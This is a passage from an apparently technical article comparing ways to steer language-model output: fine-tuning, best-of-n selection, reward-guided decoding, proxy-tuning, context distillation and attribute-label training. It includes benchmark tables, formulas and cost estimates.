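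This supports OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, but counting unchanged tokens understates the effect of training, because at every step the base model continues an answer that the tuned model began. In the *Middlemarch* example, a single changed token at the start can turn a list of questions into an answer. Once the tuned model has written "George", both models would continue with "Eliot", and the comparison would record an agreement.

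*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) retested URIAL and found that it fell short of instruction tuning on an established benchmark, especially with more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. In-context examples were a reasonable alternative when there was little data for fine-tuning. Similarly, in the 2022 comparison, two hours' work on a few-shot prompt helped GPT-3 considerably, but it still clearly lost to InstructGPT of the same size.

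### What survives when the large model is tuned too?

Most users now compare a small tuned model with a large assistant, not with a base model. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on the preferences of its instruction-tuned 9B relative. Their method works as follows:

1. The small model writes several answers to each prompt.
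2. The large model scores each answer by the average log-probability it gives to the answer's tokens, adjusted by how likely it is to pick that answer in a multiple-choice question.
3. The program turns the scores into a probability for every possible ranking of the answers.
4. The small model learns to give the rankings the same probabilities.

Ordinary preference labels record only which answer won. Here, a slightly better answer might count as the winner with a probability of 55%, and an answer that beats a harmful one with a probability of 99%. These are the results:

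| Test | 2B before | 2B after | 9B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.70 | 7.02 | 6.99 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 42.0% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 39.5% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 37.6% | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.6% | 59.3% | 87.4% |

The small model nearly matched its teacher on two chat benchmarks. On a third, AlpacaEval, it led by 17 points before the scores were corrected for length and trailed by almost 6 points afterward. In mathematics, it was still 28 points behind. LLM judges scored the chat benchmarks, so those results don't measure human preferences. The teacher was also only four and a half times as large as the small model. With Llama 3 models, a 3B student trailed its 8B teacher on AlpacaEval even without the length correction.

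*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (Jansen, 2026) compared fine-tuned and untuned Qwen3.5 models on 100 decision questions. An LLM judge preferred the tuned 9B model to the untuned 27B one 53 times. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 63%, so the result doesn't establish that the smaller model is better or that the two are equal.

The "tuned" models were trained by imitation, not on preferences. They learned to list options, weight criteria and add up scores before answering, from examples that the 27B model had generated. The "base" models are Qwen3.5 models without this extra training. Jansen doesn't say whether they were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison may not have included an unaligned model.

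The study also shows that a judge can prefer a model's answers even when their reasoning is poor. The smallest tuned model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did all its calculations correctly on only 2 of the 100 questions, but the judge preferred its answers to those of its untuned version 98 times. Larger models made far fewer mistakes, and the one with 9 billion parameters got 87 questions fully right.

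Tuning the 27B model in the same way seems to restore its lead. The tuned version beat the untuned one 61 times out of 100. Jansen's overall ranking, which combines all the comparisons, implies that the tuned 27B model would beat the tuned 9B model about 59% of the time, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure which is better.

A small model has its best chance against a large assistant on a narrow task that closely resembles its training. Goldstein and colleagues' 7B model almost matched Claude Fable 5 on tasks like those it was trained on. There is less evidence from human readers. In *Rewarding Creativity*, readers preferred a storytelling model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the storytelling model had 72 billion parameters and Google hasn't published Gemini's size, so the result doesn't show that a small model beat a much larger one.

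## What is gained by combining the methods?

Zaib and Alhazmi expect future systems to combine prompts for quick changes, fine-tuning for lasting ones and decoding rules for reliability. Existing hybrids offer different benefits. Using a reward model during generation avoids training the model that writes the text, and proxy-tuning avoids training a large model. Context distillation removes the need to send a long prompt every time, and training on attribute labels lets users adjust an attribute after training.

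### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model without training the language model. The program samples $n$ texts for the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If the language model writes a sad story 30% of the time and the reward model makes no mistakes, best-of-n returns a sad story 76% of the time with four samples ($1 - 0.7^4$) and 99.7% of the time with sixteen. The method works poorly for attributes that the language model rarely produces. If one text in 200 sounds like a British rapper, sixteen samples succeed only 8% of the time, and a 90% success rate requires 460 samples.

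The best evidence from human judges is still *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using web search, first by imitation and then with a reward model based on about 16,000 human comparisons. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model, people preferred that answer to a single one from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward only 58% of the time. Dividing the odds suggests that best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement-learning model about 61% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

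Some of this advantage may be specific to web research, because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation-trained model, both selected and unselected, so it may have scored those answers more reliably.

Best-of-n can over-optimise too. Take the earlier café reviews, in which a flawed reward model scores good reviews 1, mediocre ones 0 and strings of praise words 1.5. The program returns a string of praise whenever at least one appears among the samples:

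| Samples $n$ | Good | Mediocre | Praise words | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 1.36 | 0.54 |

The quality rises and then falls, much as it did when the developer weakened the KL penalty in training. Gao and colleagues found that for best-of-n the true reward follows

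$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and $d^2$ is the KL divergence from ordinary sampling. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement. When they compared the two methods at equal scores from the flawed reward model, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A larger reward model stood in for people in these tests.

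How much selection is safe depends on the scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems with a small Microsoft model, then used a reward model to pick one. Picking with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while picking with one of 7 billion raised it by 13.1%. Choosing at random among high-scoring answers, instead of always taking the top one, removed the loss with the weak reward model but made little difference with the strong one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy keeps improving with more samples if doubtful scores are lowered. Both studies checked answers against known solutions, which isn't possible for an attribute such as sadness.

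The cost of generation grows in proportion to $n$. At the prices assumed earlier, sixteen stories from the small model cost about $0.0064 plus scoring, less than a sixth of the price of one story from GPT-6 Astra with the long prompt. So best-of-n is worth trying before any training if the small model sometimes writes what the user wants.

### Guiding a text as it grows

Best-of-n wastes most of the text it generates. A program can instead apply the reward at each token, if it can estimate how good the finished text will be. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, change the probabilities to

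$$P_\lambda(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x_{\le t})}$$

Here $V$ is the average reward of the finished text if the original model continues from that point, and $\lambda$ is the strength. In the soup example, with the chance of a positive review as the reward, "The soup was" has a value of $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 0.46.

One way to learn $V$ is to train it to predict the finished text's reward from every fragment, as FUDGE does with labels. Another is to train each fragment's value to equal the average value of its possible next steps, as in the calculation above. The second gave less noisy estimates in a test with length as the reward.

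The program can also apply $V$ to blocks of text. It samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there. In the length test, choosing among 6 continuations per block worked about as well as choosing among 50 finished texts. When a larger language model judged replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, block selection clearly beat PPO but did not match best-of-n, and changing individual tokens brought little improvement. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found that choosing among 4 blocks of 16 tokens gave better results than best-of-16. It measured results by the lowest of several rewards, so no person judged the text there either.

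Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skip the training of $V$ and apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. For each of the 10 most probable next tokens, the program adds the token to the text, scores the result and computes

$$s(x_t) = \mathrm{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w\, r(x_{\le t})$$

where LM is the model's own score for the token, $r$ is the reward and $w$ is its weight. In its main form, it then takes the token with the highest total. GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those from ordinary generation 64% of the time, but that figure includes ties. As $w$ increased, the average reward rose and then fell, even though the test used the same reward model that had guided the text. Very high weights also made the answers less relevant to the prompt.

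The weak point is the reward model, which has learned to score only complete texts. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that scores taken from the middle of a text predicted the preferred answer 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Training the model to make its earlier scores predict the final one raised this accuracy to 88.9% without reducing accuracy on complete texts.

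Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid the problem by using a language model as the reward model. They train it on preference pairs so that the sum of its log-probabilities is higher for the chosen text than for the rejected one. It then provides a reward for every possible next token in a single run:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_r(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

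Here $P_r$ is the reward model's probability. They compared this and three other guided methods with DPO, using models of 7 billion parameters, 300 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Beats DPO | Ties | Loses to DPO | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS (scores fragments) | 24% | 5% | 71% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q (tries out continuations) | 31% | 5% | 64% | 130.5 |
| CARDS (selects short segments) | 38% | 8% | 54% | 87.1 |
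| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% | 7.3 |

GenARM's 3-point lead over DPO is well within sampling error for 300 prompts, so the two performed about equally well. Guided generation can therefore match preference training, at least when GPT-4 is the judge, but most versions of it do much worse. GenARM also has to run a second model for every token, which DPO doesn't require once training is done.

GenARM is more attractive when the writing model is too large to train. When a reward model with 7 billion parameters guided a Tulu 2 model with 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement that came from training the large model with DPO. It also beat best-of-16, which needs sixteen texts from the large model. An LLM judge again scored the texts.

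### Borrowing a small model's tuning

Proxy-tuning uses a small model's fine-tuning to steer a large model. The developer fine-tunes the small model by any method, including with a reward, and keeps the untuned version. At each token, the program adds the difference between the two small models' logits to the large model's, as in emulated fine-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Alisa Liu and her colleagues presented this as a practical substitute for tuning the large model. They steered Llama 2 70B with the tuned and untuned 7B versions. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the version that Meta had tuned directly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model gave more truthful answers than the directly tuned one. Programs and other models scored these tests, so the 88% is weak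 evidence of how people would judge the writing.

The two small models add 14 billion parameters to the large model's 70 billion, which increases memory use and the computing needed for each token by about 20%. In return, the developer trains a model a tenth of the size. If the system produces enough text, tuning the large model directly takes less computing overall, because it then runs without the two small models. Proxy-tuning also needs the large model's next-token scores, which probably rules out OpenAI's newest models, and all three models must divide text into the same tokens.

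The small model's shift doesn't depend on what the large model would do without it. If the large model already tends to write sad endings, the program still adds the full shift and may make them too sad. Multiplying the shift by a strength below 1, as in DExperts, could correct this without retraining.

A prompt can supply the shift instead of a tuned model. *SyRuP* (2026) runs the same model with the system prompt and with a neutral one, and measures how much the system prompt changes each token's logit. It adds this change, $\Delta_t$, and a learned reward, $r_t$, to the model's own logits $z_t$:

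$$s_t(v) = z_t(v) + \lambda_r\, r_t(v) + \lambda_c\, \Delta_t(v)$$

Here $v$ is a candidate token, and the two $\lambda$s set the strengths. The program chooses only among tokens that the model already gives a fairly high probability. If a request for sadness doubles the odds of "funeral", setting $\lambda_c$ to 2 and $\lambda_r$ to 0 multiplies that token's weight by another four. This makes a prompt's strength adjustable, but it requires running the model twice per token. It can also amplify a prompt's side effects, such as mentioning funerals too often when asked for sadness.

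### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. Suppose a developer has a 2,000-token prompt that reliably produces good sad stories. In the version that *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes, training works like this:

1. The model being trained, called the student, receives a short request without the long prompt and writes a story.
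2. A second copy, called the teacher, receives the long prompt, the request and the student's story, and calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point.
3. The program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. After many requests, the developer discards the long prompt and uses the student alone.

The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\middle\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\right)$$

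where $c$ is the long prompt, $x$ the request, $y$ the story, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Alternatively, the teacher can write the stories and the student learn from those. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls this the off-policy version. It is simpler, but the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Neither version needs labels or a reward model, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) points out that developers can create many specialised models this way without collecting data for each.

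The idea dates from 2021, when Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic distilled a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell and colleagues found that distilling worked examples beat ordinary training on the same examples by 9% on a task of turning questions into database queries. These scores came from automatic tests, not from readers of the output.

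When Meta trained Llama 2, the model first answered risky requests with a prompt that told it to be safe and responsible, and then learned to give similar answers without that instruction. Because the instruction made some answers worse, Meta kept a new answer only if a safety reward model scored it above the original. A developer could filter sad stories in the same way, so that the student doesn't learn from the prompt's failures. Without such a filter, the student has little chance of becoming more consistent than its teacher, and it may also learn the teacher's tendency to drift away from the prompt in long texts.

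With the earlier prices and prompt lengths, distillation saves about $0.0004 per story on a small model. If it takes $500 of computing and 10 hours of work at $75 an hour, it pays for itself after about 3 million stories, or about 320,000 with a model ten times as expensive. Caching the prompt would raise both figures. Every change to the prompt also requires another training run. Distillation therefore makes most sense for a long prompt that rarely changes, such as the page of instructions that an optimiser like GEPA can produce.

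### Labels that the user can set

Reward training and context distillation both fix an attribute's strength in the weights. Training on labels leaves the choice to the user. CTRL did this in 2019 with codes for topics and types of text, but a code such as "Horror" can't ask for slightly more or less horror. *SteerLM* (2023), by Dong, Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, uses numbers for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity:

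1. People rate a collection of answers on each attribute, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
2. That model rates a larger collection.
3. The writing model learns to predict each answer from the prompt and the answer's ratings.
4. It then writes new answers for high-quality settings, the rating model labels them, and the writing model trains on these too.

Afterwards, the user puts the desired ratings in the prompt. If $v$ is the set of ratings, training aims at

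$$P(y \mid x, v) \propto P(y \mid x)\; P(v \mid x, y)$$

This is the Bayes formula from logit manipulation, applied to whole texts, with $P(y \mid x)$ describing the training data. A request for sadness level 2 should therefore produce stories like those rated 2 rather than the saddest ones the model can write. But the top setting can't reliably produce stories sadder than the saddest training examples, and combinations that are rare in the data, such as a very sad and very funny story, may work poorly.

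In Dong and colleagues' tests, both people and an LLM judge preferred SteerLM's answers to those of several models trained with RLHF. This is evidence of general quality, but it doesn't show whether a humour setting of 3 reliably produces more humour than a setting of 2. The result from NVIDIA's follow-up, *HelpSteer* (2023), has the same limitation. *HelpSteer* collected ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity for about 37,000 answers, and a version of Llama 2 70B trained on them scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Labroo and colleagues' ranking test, which checks whether five texts come out in the requested order, would better measure how well the labels control the output.

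Separate ratings can also help avoid reward models' bias toward long answers. If people rate verbosity on its own, a user can ask for high quality and low verbosity.

The extra work is in the ratings, since people have to score each text on every attribute. The writing model then needs only ordinary supervised training, and a few numbers in the prompt add very little computation. Adding an attribute later requires rating the data again and retraining the model.

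Guided generation can also leave the settings to the user. GenARM trains one reward model per attribute and raises each one's probabilities to a power that the user chooses:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \prod_i P_{r,i}(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues steered a model during generation with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the results comparable to those of reinforcement learning, which needed a new training run for every balance between the two attributes. A pair of 7B reward models could also steer a 65B model. Each additional attribute requires running another reward model at every token. *PARM* (2025) reduces this computation by using a single reward model that takes into account how much weight the user gives each attribute, and *UniARM* (2026) develops the approach further.

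These weights set how strongly the program pushes towards more of an attribute, whereas SteerLM's ratings specify the level wanted. Someone who wants a slightly sad story can request level 1 from a model like SteerLM's. With weights, they would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, and the same value could make one story barely sad and another bleak, depending on how each began.
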